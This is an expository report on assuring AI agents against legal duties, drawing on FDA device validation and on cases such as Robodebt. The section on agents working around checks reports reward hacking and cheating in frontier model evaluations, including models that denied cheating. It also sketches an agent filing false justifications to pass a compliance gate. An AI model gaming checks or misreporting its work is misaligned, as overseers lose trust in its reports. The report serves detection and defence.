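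FDA's example record is for a spreadsheet that charts defects. A tester typed text into a field meant for numbers, and the row showed an error. The maker added a rule that allows only numbers, repeated the test and recorded both results. An assessor learns more from this record than from a bare "passed" because it shows what went wrong and what the maker did about it.

### An agent that handles nonconformance reports

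A nonconformance is a failure to meet a requirement, such as a batch of catheters with weak seals. In the first worked example in FDA's guidance, a maker buys software to manage its response to such failures and assesses three functions:

| Function | What happens if it fails | High process risk? | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a record and assign an owner | The paperwork is late, but staff still separate and label the affected product | No | Exploratory |
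| Capture an electronic signature | The maker may break record-keeping rules | No | Scenarios with users |
| Ask whether products already shipped need correction or removal | A necessary recall may never start | Yes | Detailed scripts, repeated in various scenarios |

Suppose the maker now gives this work to an agent. Factory staff write reports in their own words, and the agent opens the records, assigns owners and works out whether any affected product has left the factory. If so, it asks a manager whether to recall the product. Otherwise, it closes the record after the repair.

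The intended uses and risks are similar, but the agent can fail in a new way, by misreading a report. For example, a report might mention one lot in the warehouse and another that went to a hospital. If the agent overlooks the second lot, it won't ask the manager about a recall. The scripted tests therefore need reports with several lots, indirect references to shipping and wrong lot numbers. The tester should run each test many times, because a language model may interpret the same report differently from run to run.

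The maker's record for this function could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Intended use | Ask a manager about a recall whenever an affected lot has shipped |
| Risk | High, because a missed question could leave a faulty product in use |
| Version tested | Model version, and hashes of the prompt, tool descriptions and policy |
| Test | 40 written reports, 10 runs each |
| Problem found | The agent overlooked a shipped lot in 6 runs, all on one report that named two lots |
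| Change | Staff scan the barcode of every affected lot. The gate looks up each lot in the shipping system and won't let the agent close a record for a shipped lot until a manager has decided about a recall |
| Retest | The agent overlooked the lot in 5 runs, and the gate blocked the closure each time |
| Conclusion | Acceptable with the gate in place |
| Responsible people | Tester, approving manager and date |

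After the change, the agent was about as unreliable as before, but its mistake no longer closed the record. The barcodes matter because a gate that got its lot numbers from the agent would have missed the same lot the agent did. The maker also has to test the gate as a high-risk function. And it has to check each day that every factory report has a record, because the gate can't catch a report that the agent ignored.

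If the maker relies on the gate's decision records to show that the software remains valid, it should also check FDA's rules on electronic records. These rules generally apply to electronic documents that a maker needs as evidence of validation, but don't apply to routine activity logs that it doesn't need for that purpose.

In FDA's example, a signature function that might break record-keeping rules is not high risk, because its failure would not foreseeably make a device unsafe. That test is reasonable for a safety regulator, but under it the hospital might rate its own agent's wrongful release of psychotherapy notes as low risk, because nobody was physically hurt. To use FDA's steps for legal duties, a firm has to replace "compromises safety" with a measure of the harm the particular law is meant to prevent.

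### Agreeing on changes in advance

Software that is itself a device faces stricter rules. Its maker generally needs FDA's authorization before selling it and again before making a change that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. This is awkward for AI software, which makers want to retrain often. In December 2022 Congress gave FDA explicit authority to approve predetermined change control plans, in which a maker describes future changes and how it will check them. FDA reviews the plan along with the device, and the maker can then make those changes without applying again.

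The current guidance is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). It recommends that a plan have three parts:

1. a description of the planned changes
2. the method for developing, checking and introducing them
3. an assessment of their benefits and risks.

Suppose a company sells software that finds fractures on X-rays. Its plan might allow it to retrain the software on images from new scanners, but to release the new version only if it finds at least 460 of 500 confirmed fractures (92 percent) and doesn't raise more false alarms than before.

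The International Medical Device Regulators Forum's *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026) recommends acceptance criteria that are quantitative, statistically sound, appropriate to the risk and clinically meaningful. The fracture plan has a statistical weakness. A version that would find only 90 percent of fractures in the long run still has about an 8 percent chance of finding at least 460 of these 500. If the company kept testing new versions, one would eventually pass by luck. The plan should limit the number of attempts or require new images for each one.

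IMDRF limits the plan to changes that keep the device within its original intended use, so the company could not use the plan to start detecting tumors. Changing the plan itself will usually require a new authorization.

FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), since replaced by a 2025 version, explained that deviating from an authorized plan would generally make the device "adulterated and misbranded". Selling such a device across state lines is illegal, and FDA can seek a seizure or an injunction. The 2025 version also describes when a change still needs a new application, as Brown and Szewczyk point out in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025).

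The law also limits how far small changes can add up. A company can often get a new device cleared by showing that it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. If the older device has a change plan, the company has to compare its new device with the version FDA reviewed before any changes under the plan. A firm that updates an agent every month could likewise compare each version with the one it originally approved as well as with last month's.

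FDA has not settled how to handle changes to generative AI in medical devices. In August 2026 it published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that is neither draft nor final guidance. The paper covers both agentic systems and general-purpose models (FDA, 2026). It discusses changes a model's developer makes that the device company did not request, and retesting against thresholds fixed in advance (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026). It also discusses letting FDA hold a file about a model, but submitting one would not authorize the model for use in any device, and the device company would still have to show that its own product was safe and effective. Comments closed on October 19. In the fiscal year that began in October 2026, FDA aims to draft guidance on generative AI and to finalize its separate guidance on managing AI devices over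 their lifetime, which has been a draft since January 2025 (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

### Assurance cases and infusion pumps

An assurance case arranges a manufacturer's evidence, such as test results, proofs, inspection reports and incident data, into an argument. The argument starts with a claim, such as "this pump is acceptably safe", and divides it into smaller claims until each has evidence to support it. The assurance case also states the argument's assumptions.

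FDA turned to assurance cases for infusion pumps, which deliver drugs or fluids into a patient's body at a controlled rate. Between 2005 and 2009, it received about 56,000 reports of adverse events involving these pumps, and software defects were one of the causes. In guidance completed in 2014, FDA recommended that makers submit an assurance case with their applications.

Researchers at FDA and the University of Pennsylvania worked on the software itself. They wrote safety requirements for a generic pump of the kind that lets patients give themselves an extra dose of painkiller, called a bolus, by pressing a button. One requirement is that the pump can't deliver a bolus while it is running its startup self-test. In logic, this is

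□(self-test → ¬bolus),

which means "at every moment, if the self-test is running, the pump is not delivering a bolus". The team built a model of the pump's software as a set of states, such as testing, infusing and alarming, with rules for moving between them. A program called a model checker then explored every state the model could reach and looked for one that broke the requirement. The team generated code from the checked model and tested it on a physical pump.

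The method did not work for every requirement. For example, the pump must stop at once if a fault occurs, without finishing the current motor stroke. Engineers can't check this with a model that leaves out motor strokes, so they have to add that detail or, like Airbus, test the program on the real hardware.

The hospital could write an assurance case for its agent:

| Claim | Evidence | Main weakness |
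|---|---|---|
| Every release passes through the gate | Reconciliation with the records system's log | Exports that neither log captures |
| The gate applies the approved policy | Hashes, settings and replayed decisions | A server that the assessor missed |
| The attributes are true | Samples checked against insurers' records | A clerk who misstates the purpose |
| The policy permits only lawful releases | Lawyers' reasoning, expert test cases and outside review | A shared misreading of the law |

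The first three claims together support A ⊆ S, and the fourth is S ⊆ L. Stating the claims separately makes it harder to hide a weak one behind a strong one. For example, ten thousand replayed decisions strongly support the second claim but add no support to the fourth.

An assurance case can still be misleading, because the people who write it usually want the product approved and may look only for evidence in its favor. A reviewer should try to defeat each claim, for example by searching for an export route that the hospital left out. If the case ends in a formal proof, the reviewer should also ask where the requirement came from. Engineers and doctors could derive the pump's requirements by working backward from known injuries, but the hospital has to derive its requirements from the words of a regulation.

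### When to test again

Two ideas from device regulation would transfer well to agents. The first is to approve an agent for a stated use, such as answering insurers' routine requests for payment records. If staff later want it to answer subpoenas, the hospital needs a new approval, even if the software hasn't changed. A default-deny gate can help enforce this by blocking any use the approval doesn't cover.

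The second is to decide in advance which changes will require new tests. In one of FDA's factory examples, a cloud vendor updates its software automatically. The contract requires the vendor to describe each change and its test results. The device maker assesses how the change affects its own use and tests accordingly. For one set of functions, the maker can rerun an automated script after every update.

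For an agent, the triggers could be:

| Change | How the firm would notice | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| The provider updates the model | Notice under the contract, plus regular runs of fixed test cases | Tests of labels, written replies and any other output the firm relies on |
| Someone edits the agent's prompt | A new hash | The same tests |
| A tool gains a function or argument | Comparison of its description with the schema | Test calls through every route, and the solver's checks under the new schema |
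| Someone edits the policy | A new hash | The solver's checks, the lawyers' test cases and legal approval |
| A database starts recording an attribute differently | Notice from its owner, plus regular samples | Checks of the attribute against its source |
| A person stops reviewing the agent's work | A staffing or procedure change | The whole risk assessment |

A change in the law needs its own trigger, because none of the software changes when it happens.

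The model is the hardest part to monitor, because a firm that uses a provider's copy depends on the provider to tell it when the model changes. Fixed test cases will reveal a large change but may miss a small one. A set of ten cases could easily have missed the drop of two correct answers in 68 that Simpson and colleagues found in one model. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) lists detecting changes in outside models among the issues in FDA's discussion paper, so device makers have the same problem.

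Retesting everything after every change would be wasteful. If the hospital replaces the model but leaves the policy, engine and schema alone, Cedar will return the same decision for the same request, so earlier proofs about the policy still hold. But the new model may send different requests, and it may be easier to persuade to type notes into a chat, so the hospital should repeat the tests of those behaviors.

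For policies, a predetermined change plan could use a criterion stricter than anything available for X-ray software. Let S be the set of actions the approved policy permits and S′ the set that a revised policy permits. A solver can check whether S′ ⊆ S. If it is, and if S ⊆ L was true, then

S′ ⊆ S ⊆ L,

so the revised policy permits nothing unlawful either. The hospital could therefore agree with its assessor that engineers may tighten the policy without another legal review, provided the solver confirms the containment. The plan would also need a list of lawful requests that the new policy must still allow, because a policy that blocked everything would pass the first check. Any change that permits something new would go back to the lawyers.

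This assumes that the original approval was right and that the law, the schema and the meaning of the attributes haven't changed. If the enrollment system starts recording coverage dates differently, the solver will still compare the two policies correctly, but both may now permit releases that the lawyers never considered.

### Where the comparison with devices fails

The fracture software's test set has correct answers because a later scan or an operation can confirm whether a bone was broken. The company can therefore count how often its software was right. For many legal duties, there is no similar way to confirm whether someone complied. If the hospital sends an insurer six months of notes, no test can show whether that was the minimum necessary. HHS or a court might decide, but most disclosures never reach either.

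The hospital could ask its lawyers to label 500 past requests as lawful or unlawful, then require the policy to match 98 percent of the labels. This test would be useful, but it measures agreement with the lawyers, so it can't reveal a misreading of the law that they all share. Adding test cases would reduce the statistical uncertainty but wouldn't correct that mistake. The hospital should keep the lawyers' reasons along with their labels, so that it can find and relabel the affected cases if HHS issues a ruling.

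Some duties are much closer to the device case. Anyone with the records can check whether the hospital answered a patient's request for their own information within the legal deadline, currently 30 days, or whether a requester was who they claimed to be. A firm can set numerical criteria for these duties in advance and measure failures directly. The same agent may have duties of both kinds, so a good result on deadlines is no evidence that it follows the minimum necessary rule.

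Device regulators also accept some errors if the benefits outweigh the risks. Fracture software that misses a few breaks may still help patients overall. But a hospital usually can't excuse an unlawful disclosure by showing that its agent answered thousands of other requests faster. The overall error rate may help show that the hospital made reasonable efforts, though HHS would still have to judge that disclosure under the Privacy Rule.

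Finally, change plans depend on a regulator that reviews products before they are sold. HHS doesn't authorize a hospital's disclosure software in advance, so the hospital can agree on a plan with its own assessor but can't get the protection FDA gives a device maker. Following the plan would show that the hospital had managed its changes carefully, but not that the changes were lawful.

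## How an agent can satisfy its policy and still break the law

A divergence is a case in which the policy and the duty give different answers about the same conduct. Some divergences are plain encoding mistakes, such as a missing date condition. Others arise even when the encoding is careful and the gate works as designed, so the decision records look just like those of a firm that obeyed the law. Each breaks the argument about A (what the agent does), S (what the policy permits) and L (what the law allows) at a particular point:

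| What goes wrong | Where the argument fails |
|---|---|
| A number stands in for a vague standard | S ⊆ L |
| An attribute is false | A ⊆ S, although the record shows a permitted action |
| Each action is lawful but the series is not | S ⊆ L, once S and L contain whole courses of conduct |
| The law requires an action that nobody takes | Neither premise, because the argument covers only actions taken |
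| The agent breaks the law in what it writes | A ⊆ S, if the gate doesn't check messages |
| The law changes and the policy doesn't | S ⊆ L, from the date of the change |
| The firm or the agent works to pass the check | Either premise, depending on what the check misses |

### A number in place of a judgement

The Privacy Rule limits the hospital's routine releases to what is "reasonably necessary" for the purpose. A gate can't apply those words, so suppose the lawyers settle on six months of notes for any insurer deciding whether to approve a hip replacement. Two patients need the operation:

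| | Notes from the last six months | Of these, about the hip | Older notes about the hip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient 1 | 14 | 3 | 0 |
| Patient 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

For Patient 1, the gate sends 14 notes, including 11 about a miscarriage and treatment for depression. For Patient 2, it sends four notes but withholds the five the insurer needs, which describe the treatments that failed. A longer limit would help Patient 2 but release more unrelated notes about patients like Patient 1. The regulation allows standard protocols for routine requests, so a six-month limit isn't unlawful in itself. But the protocol has to limit releases to what is reasonably necessary, and it would be hard to argue that the 11 notes are.

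The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, in *The Concept of Law* (1961), explained why general words leave cases like these open. A rule that bans vehicles from a park plainly covers an ordinary car, but it is unclear whether it covers a child's electric toy car. Hart called this "open texture". Lawmakers can't remove it, because they can't foresee every combination of facts and haven't decided what they would want in cases they never imagined. Fixing the meaning in advance gives certainty but prejudges cases nobody has seen yet. The hospital has to do this to some extent, because its gate returns a decision on every request.

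Louis Kaplow's article *Rules versus Standards* (1992) helps in deciding when a numerical rule is worth writing. A rule, such as a speed limit of 55 miles per hour, gets its content before people act. A standard, such as a ban on driving at an excessive speed, gets much of its content afterwards, when a court judges what someone did. Rules take more work to write and standards take more work to apply, so rules make most sense for conduct that is common and similar from case to case. If the hospital's lawyers need 40 hours to work out what insurers require for a hip replacement, and reviewing one request takes 15 minutes, the rule saves time after 160 requests. For an operation with five requests a year, reaching that point would take 32 years. This ignores the rule's mistakes, which would push the break-even point further away.

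Kaplow was writing about lawmakers, who can replace a standard with a rule. A hospital can adopt a six-month limit for its own use, but that limit doesn't replace the legal standard, and HHS can decide afterward that six months was too much.

An assessor can list every number in the policy that doesn't appear in the regulation and ask where each one came from. A lawyer can then judge a sample of requests from each side of the limit without knowing what the gate decided. The best remedy is to keep the number for typical requests, add an attribute for what each note is about, and send unusual requests to a reviewer. This takes staff time, and the new attribute can be wrong.

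Proxies can also stand in for facts. NOMOS's gate treated any payment to a known payee as one the customer had requested, so its agent's diverted payments got through. The Australian government used a proxy for a fact on a much larger scale.

### Robodebt

Robodebt was an automated scheme for recovering welfare payments from people who had supposedly under-reported their earnings. Australian benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight, but the tax office's figures were for a whole year. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes how the scheme filled the gap:

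1. It took the person's income from employment for the year and spread it evenly over the fortnights.
2. It compared this average with what the person had reported for each fortnight on benefits.
3. If the average was higher, it invited the person to prove that they had not under-reported.
4. If they couldn't, the agency demanded repayment.

Suppose someone earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no income. They earned A$13,000 that year, an average of A$500 over 26 fortnights. The program therefore infers A$500 of hidden income in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits, or A$6,500 in all, although every report was true. An article in The Conversation points out that averaging is especially unreliable for students, because their academic year doesn't match the tax year.

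The Robodebt software, unlike Knight Capital's router, did what its designers intended. The same inputs always produced the same debt, so an auditor testing operating effectiveness against the department's business rules could have passed it. But averaging did not follow the method of calculating income that the Social Security Act required. LSJ, an Australian legal magazine, quotes the central objection that nobody can be satisfied from an annual figure about what a person earned in a particular past fortnight. Asking people to disprove the debt didn't fix this. The scheme went back to the 2010–11 tax year, so someone might have needed payslips that were years old.

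The New Daily (2023) reported that the government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people. After several class actions, the total cost to the government has passed A$2.4 billion, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026).

By the end of 2016, critics were saying publicly that the averages were inaccurate and possibly unlawful. An assessor could have checked the accuracy by comparing the averages with payslips for a few hundred people. Checking the lawfulness would have required the government's own legal advice. Advice from 2014 had warned that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation, but the proposal that went to Cabinet the next year disclosed neither the averaging nor the legal problem.

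The Robodebt Royal Commission recommended that any proposal resting on legal advice about whether the law has to change should state whether the government's own solicitor has reviewed and agreed with that advice. A hospital's assessor could ask for something similar for each important rule, including any advice that disagreed with the final reading. This works only if the firm hands everything over. In 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates government agencies, examined Robodebt and concluded that it complied with the law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that an official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during that investigation. The scheme resumed and ran for over two more years, until the Solicitor-General advised that aspects of the averaging were unlawful.

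### A false attribute

A policy can state the duty correctly and still let unlawful actions through if one of its facts is wrong. Suppose 2 percent of the hospital's next 100,000 disclosures would include restricted notes, meaning notes that it may not send without the patient's authorization. A classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, labels each proposed release, and the gate blocks those labeled restricted. The classifier misses 1 percent of the restricted releases and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest:

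| | Restricted notes | No restricted notes |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed disclosures | 2,000 | 98,000 |
| Gate blocks | 1,980 | 980 |
| Gate allows | **20** | 97,020 |

The hospital makes 20 unlawful releases and logs all of them as compliant. The policy forbids releasing restricted notes, so these releases were never in S, but the gate's own records would not show this.

Random checks are a poor way to find so few errors. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one of the 20, a lawyer would have to read about 13,500 of the 97,040 allowed releases. Checking the releases where mistakes are likely works better. If 3,000 of the allowed releases concern patients who have seen a psychotherapist, and 18 of the 20 errors are among them, reading about 460 of those would give the same chance, but the lawyer would never see the other two errors.

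The clearest sign of a false attribute is a second source that contradicts it, such as a bill for a therapy session on the same day as a note labeled unrestricted. The best remedy is to replace the guess with a recorded fact. The Privacy Rule defines psychotherapy notes as notes the therapist keeps separate from the rest of the record, so the gate could check where the hospital stores a note instead of interpreting its wording. If a restriction depends on what an ordinary note is about, a person or program still has to read the note.

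False attributes occur in official systems too. Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework moves job seekers who repeatedly miss appointments or fail to meet other requirements into a "Penalty Zone", where further failures cost them money. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), IT staff discovered in April 2020 that an error had kept an estimated 1,165 people in the zone for too long. Even a correct penalty rule would have given wrong results for someone who should already have left the zone.

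### Lawful actions that add up to a breach

US law requires banks to report large cash transactions and makes it a crime to split one up to avoid the report. If the threshold is $10,000 and a company's agent schedules three deposits of $9,000, a gate that checks each deposit separately approves all three. Whether splitting the money this way is a crime depends on why the company did it.

A time-based limit has the same weakness over a longer period. Suppose the hospital notices that an insurer could collect a year of notes in monthly pieces, so it allows each insurer at most three months of a patient's notes in any 30 days. An insurer that asks for three months of notes every 31 days still has the full year 93 days after its first request.

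An assessor can look for requests that cluster just inside a limit or arrive the day after a period resets. If deposits normally vary widely but a fifth of them fall between $9,000 and $9,999, someone should find out why.

The remedy is a running total across every session and agent. The hospital also has to decide how far back the total goes and who counts as the same requester, since an insurer may use several clerks and an outside contractor. But a total can't be used to determine purpose, because a shop that takes in $9,000 a day makes the same deposits as one that is hiding a larger sum. A person therefore has to investigate before anyone concludes that the series was unlawful.

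### Duties that nobody carries out

A gate that blocks forbidden calls can't make a required call happen. In 2022 the Australian Parliament required the head of the employment department to issue a Digital Protections Framework, a set of safeguards for people who use the government's online employment services. The department drafted the framework, then deferred it so it would fit with wider government rules on automated decisions. More than three years after Parliament imposed the duty, the Commonwealth Ombudsman found that the framework still didn't exist. The software kept deciding cases without it, and no log of those decisions would have recorded the omission.

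Parliament had set no deadline, which made the breach easier to overlook. The Ombudsman thought the head of the department should have aimed to act as soon as reasonably practicable. The amended Privacy Rule adds a similar duty. The hospital will have to answer patients' requests for their own information as soon as practicable, and within 15 days at the latest. A timer can enforce the 15-day limit, but an answer on day 15 may still be late if a clerk could easily have answered on day two.

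For the 15-day duty, an assessor can check whether answers cluster on the last day or two, which suggests that staff are pacing their work by the timer. The firm should also keep a list of all its legal duties, with the trigger and deadline for each, and compare it with what happened. The comparison will miss a duty if nobody records its trigger. A patient might ask for her records in the middle of a chat about a bill, and if the agent doesn't recognize this as a formal request, the timer never starts.

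### Unlawful statements

An agent can break the law without calling a tool. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a customer asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares after a death in the family. The chatbot told him he could apply for the discount after buying his ticket. But the airline didn't give this discount for travel that had already taken place, and it refused the refund. A tribunal in British Columbia found negligent misrepresentation and awarded the customer about C$650 in damages, rejecting the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A gate that applied the fare rules to refunds would have correctly blocked this one, but the airline would still have been liable for the chatbot's answer.

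The hospital's agent could similarly tell a patient that she has to collect her records in person. If she gives up, the agent makes no tool call and there is no decision record. Sending every message through the gate lets the hospital control who receives it, but a Cedar rule can't check whether the message is true.

Conversations that end without a tool call are a good place for an assessor to start, because a wrong answer may be why no call followed. The assessor can compare the agent's statements with the firm's published terms and the law. For statements with legal consequences, such as instructions for getting one's records or disputing a charge, the safest remedy is wording that lawyers approve in advance and the agent can't alter. That wording covers only the questions the lawyers foresaw. For other questions, the firm has to rely on a second model to check the replies, and that model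 will sometimes be wrong.

### A law that changes

The law behind the Targeted Compliance Framework also changed while the software stayed the same. Until April 2022, the law stated that the decision-maker "must" reduce or cancel a person's payment if the person had persistently failed to meet requirements and had no reasonable excuse. An amendment replaced "must" with "may" and required the decision-maker to consider whether the penalty was appropriate. The government's explanatory notes gave the example of someone who misses a morning appointment but attends later the same day.

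The software continued to apply the old law. A staff member decided whether the excuse was reasonable and, if it wasn't, recorded the failure. The system then cancelled the payment before anyone could exercise the new discretion. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found that the cancellations were unlawful. They affected 964 people before the department paused them in July 2024. Another 45 people then lost payments through automated cancellations under a different section, and the department didn't pause those cancellations until September.

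Services Australia, the agency that runs the payments, asked about the removal of "must" and wrote that it was "critically important" to meet. The employment department replied that the amendment was meant to support existing processes, not change them. The department's policy team assumed that the lawyers understood the automation, while the lawyers assumed that the policy team understood what the amendment would do.

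Quality checks missed the error for 17 months. The department tested whether the software followed its business rules, but those rules contained the same error. Services Australia's checkers looked for decisions that legislation didn't support, but they believed it supported these cancellations. Outside lawyers raised the problem in September 2023 while advising on another matter, and the department took almost ten more months to pause the cancellations.

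An assessor could have compared the date of each rule's last legal review with the dates of amendments to the provision behind it. The hospital can make this comparison itself if it keeps a log linking each rule to its source and names a person to be told about every amendment. But an alert alone would not have helped in Australia, because the staff knew about the amendment and wrongly concluded that nothing had to change. If the person responsible decides that no change is needed, they should have to write down why, and someone outside the team should review the reason. The hospital also needs to track rulings, since a court or HHS can settle what "reasonably necessary" means without changing the text of the regulation. If many hospitals share one policy, it goes out of date for all of them at the same time.

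The hospital could also give each legal approval an expiry date, but it would then have to decide what the gate does when an approval expires. Blocking releases to insurers until a lawyer looks again would cause delay but little lasting harm. In the Australian system, the safe choice would have been to keep paying people and stop the cancellations.

The department eventually commissioned two reviews. According to DEWR's *Secretary’s statement in response to the Ombudsman’s report*, one examined the IT system against policy and business rules, and the other examined whether decisions followed the legislation. The first review corresponds roughly to the premise A ⊆ S and the second to S ⊆ L. Deloitte's IT review concluded in June 2025 that nobody could give assurance about the integrity of decisions made by the system in its current form.

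### When a refusal breaks the law

Default deny is not safe if the law gives someone a right to what they asked for. Job seekers in Australia were receiving less than the estimated poverty line even before any penalty, and someone whose payment the system cancelled had to wait four weeks and apply again. Wrongly blocking a benefit payment can therefore do at least as much harm as wrongly allowing one.

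Suppose a recently married patient asks the hospital for her own records under her new surname. The identity check finds no match, so the gate blocks the release. If nobody follows up, the hospital breaks its duty to give patients access to their own information. The decision record shows "deny", which looks like evidence that the gate is working.

Wrongful refusals are hard to count because the person who knows about the mistake is outside the firm. Suppose the gate refuses 1,000 requests, 50 people object and 30 of them turn out to be right. At least 30 refusals were then wrong, but the assessor can't apply the same 60% rate to the other 950, since people with a good case are more likely to object. Estimating how many of those were wrong requires a random sample of them.

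The firm should tell each person why it refused and how to reach a reviewer who can depart from the policy. A reviewer who only reapplies the rule will reach the same answer, as Services Australia's checkers did. Even a good appeal process misses people who are too ill, busy or discouraged to use it, so the firm has to sample refusals without waiting for complaints.

### Volkswagen's defeat device

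In every case so far, the firm could have been trying to comply, but a firm can also design its product to pass the test. Volkswagen sold about 590,000 diesel vehicles from model years 2009 to 2016 in the United States with software that detected emissions tests. The cars ran their full emissions controls only during the test, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. In normal driving they emitted nitrogen oxides, which harm health, at up to 40 times the legal standard.

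The laboratory results were accurate because the cars met the standard during the test, and repeating the same test would have produced more passes. The difference between emissions in and outside the laboratory came to light after researchers at West Virginia University and the International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-governmental organization, did their own analysis and questioned the emissions levels, according to Automotive Fleet. A week after accusing Volkswagen in September 2015, the EPA announced that its compliance program would include screening for defeat devices. Volkswagen later agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and $1.5 billion to settle civil claims. Its plea agreement with the US Department of Justice also required an independent compliance monitor.

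A firm with a gate could do something similar by applying a strict policy to an assessor's requests and a loose one to everyone else's. If a regulator treated each blocked call as a near miss, the firm could also improve its record by loosening the policy for everyone until the gate blocked almost nothing.

To check whether an agent behaves differently under test than in ordinary use, the assessor should send some unannounced test requests that look like normal ones and compare the policy hashes in the resulting decision records with those in the rest of the log. However, nobody can measure whether a release was the minimum necessary.

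### Agents that work around a check

An agent may try to satisfy a check without doing the task properly, even if nobody at the firm wants it to. Researchers call this reward hacking, and current models differ widely in how often they do it. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, records how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. Some of the newest models cheated in only about 1 percent of runs, while another cheated in almost a fifth. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in the institute's tests on cybersecurity tasks, most of the models would not admit to cheating when asked.

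None of these tests used a compliance gate, so they don't show how often the hospital's agent would cheat, but they make it unwise to assume it never would. An agent under pressure to finish requests might learn that Rule 2 allows the release of an entire chart if a justification is on file, then file "needed for review" as the justification. The gate would allow the release, and the log would show a justified exception.

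A simple script can search the decision records, list every refusal that was soon followed by an almost identical call that succeeded, and show which attribute changed. If the agent asked for fewer months of notes, it responded as the designers hoped. If it asked for the same notes but changed the stated purpose or added a justification, someone should check whether the new claim was true. Many justifications with the same wording would also be a warning sign.

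The best remedy is to get the justification from a privacy officer instead of the agent, just as the stated purpose comes from a person. Firms that run several agents should also limit what the agents see of one another's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, found that agents often copied a teammate's cheat after seeing it, even when the record showed that a reviewer had rejected it. Blocking one agent's cheat may therefore not stop the others from trying it.

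Taking these attributes away from the agent doesn't help if it can persuade the privacy officer to file a weak justification. The hospital has to read transcripts to detect this, and its review can miss cases. NIST, the US standards institute, had people confirm each case of successful cheating that its transcript-review tool reported, but warned that the tool might have missed others.

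## How much legal weight a passed check could carry

Under the hospital's six-month rule, the gate released 14 notes about a patient who needed a hip replacement, and 11 of them had nothing to do with her hip. Suppose she finds out and complains to HHS. The hospital can easily show that its gate approved the release, but how much this helps depends on what legal effect a passed check has. There are five main possibilities, from weakest to strongest:

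| Effect | What the hospital must prove | What HHS must prove | Result for the 14 notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One item of evidence | Nothing extra | The release broke the rule | HHS can win by pointing to the notes |
| Fewer or shorter inspections | Its gate has been running properly | The release broke the rule | HHS still investigates the complaint |
| Lower penalty | It deserves the reduction | The release broke the rule | The violation stands, but the fine falls |
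| Rebuttable presumption of compliance | It used an approved policy properly | The release broke the rule anyway | HHS can still win, with more work |
| Conclusive safe harbor | It used an approved policy properly | The hospital failed one of the conditions | The hospital wins if it met the conditions |

### One item of evidence

A passed check can serve as evidence under existing law. If HHS proposes to fine a hospital and the hospital contests the fine, HHS's hearing rules (45 CFR 160.534) require the department to show that a violation more likely than not occurred. The hospital has to prove any defense and any reason for reducing the fine.

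The decision record helps both sides. It shows that the hospital had a protocol and followed it, which is some evidence of reasonable efforts. But it also saves HHS the work of establishing what the hospital sent, and the approval history shows that the hospital chose the six-month limit itself. HHS would then only have to argue that 11 notes on other subjects were not reasonably necessary for a decision about a hip, and it would probably succeed.

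The record is more useful on two points that the hospital has to prove. First, HIPAA presumes that an unlawful disclosure is a breach the hospital must report to the patient, unless the hospital demonstrates a low probability that the information was compromised. A record showing that the notes went only to an insurer, which must follow the same Privacy Rule, would help. Second, HHS can't impose a fine if the hospital shows that the violation was not due to willful neglect and that it corrected the problem within 30 days of when it knew, or should have known, about the violation. The hospital could find similar releases within that time by running a corrected policy over its old records. But it is debatable whether anyone can "correct" a disclosure once the insurer has read the notes.

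### Shorter audits and smaller fines

The closest US precedent for the next two effects is a January 2021 law on cybersecurity in health care. The law, in govinfo's *Title 42*, requires HHS to consider whether an organization has "adequately demonstrated" that it had recognized security practices in place for at least the previous 12 months. If it has, HHS may reduce a fine, end an audit early or soften a settlement. The organization chooses its practices from NIST's standards, a health-care program under the Cybersecurity Act of 2015, or other programs that regulations recognize. HHS can't increase an organization's fine for not taking part, and it keeps all its enforcement powers.

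HHS's Office for Civil Rights, which enforces HIPAA, released a video about the law on October 31, 2022, according to Locke Lord's *Office of Civil Rights Guidance on Recognized Security Practices* (2022). The HIPAA Journal's *OCR Explains HITECH Recognized Security Practices* reports that an organization has to show the office that it uses the practices consistently throughout the enterprise, with dates covering the 12 months. Documents showing only that it adopted the practices, or plans to, are not enough.

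This is close to what auditors mean by operating effectiveness, but the office's examples of evidence, which include meeting minutes, training materials and screenshots, are less demanding. A year of decision records, reconciled with a second log, would be much better evidence that a control was in use.

The law wouldn't help with the 14 notes. It covers only the Security Rule, the part of HIPAA on protecting electronic records, and the office has confirmed that recognized practices don't count in Privacy Rule investigations. Recognized practices could count if a thief copied charts using the agent's old reporting password. The ordinary penalty rules would apply to the 14 notes, and under those rules fines rise with the degree of fault. Evidence that the hospital tested its gate and reviewed its six-month limit could keep the violation out of willful neglect, the category with the highest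 fines.

### Rebuttable presumptions

Under the EU's AI Act, a high-risk AI system, such as one that scores people's credit, is presumed to meet a requirement of the Act if it meets a technical standard that covers that requirement. European standards bodies write these standards at the European Commission's request, and the presumption applies only once the Commission has published a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. The authorities can still find that the system breaks the Act, for example because the standard itself has a shortcoming.

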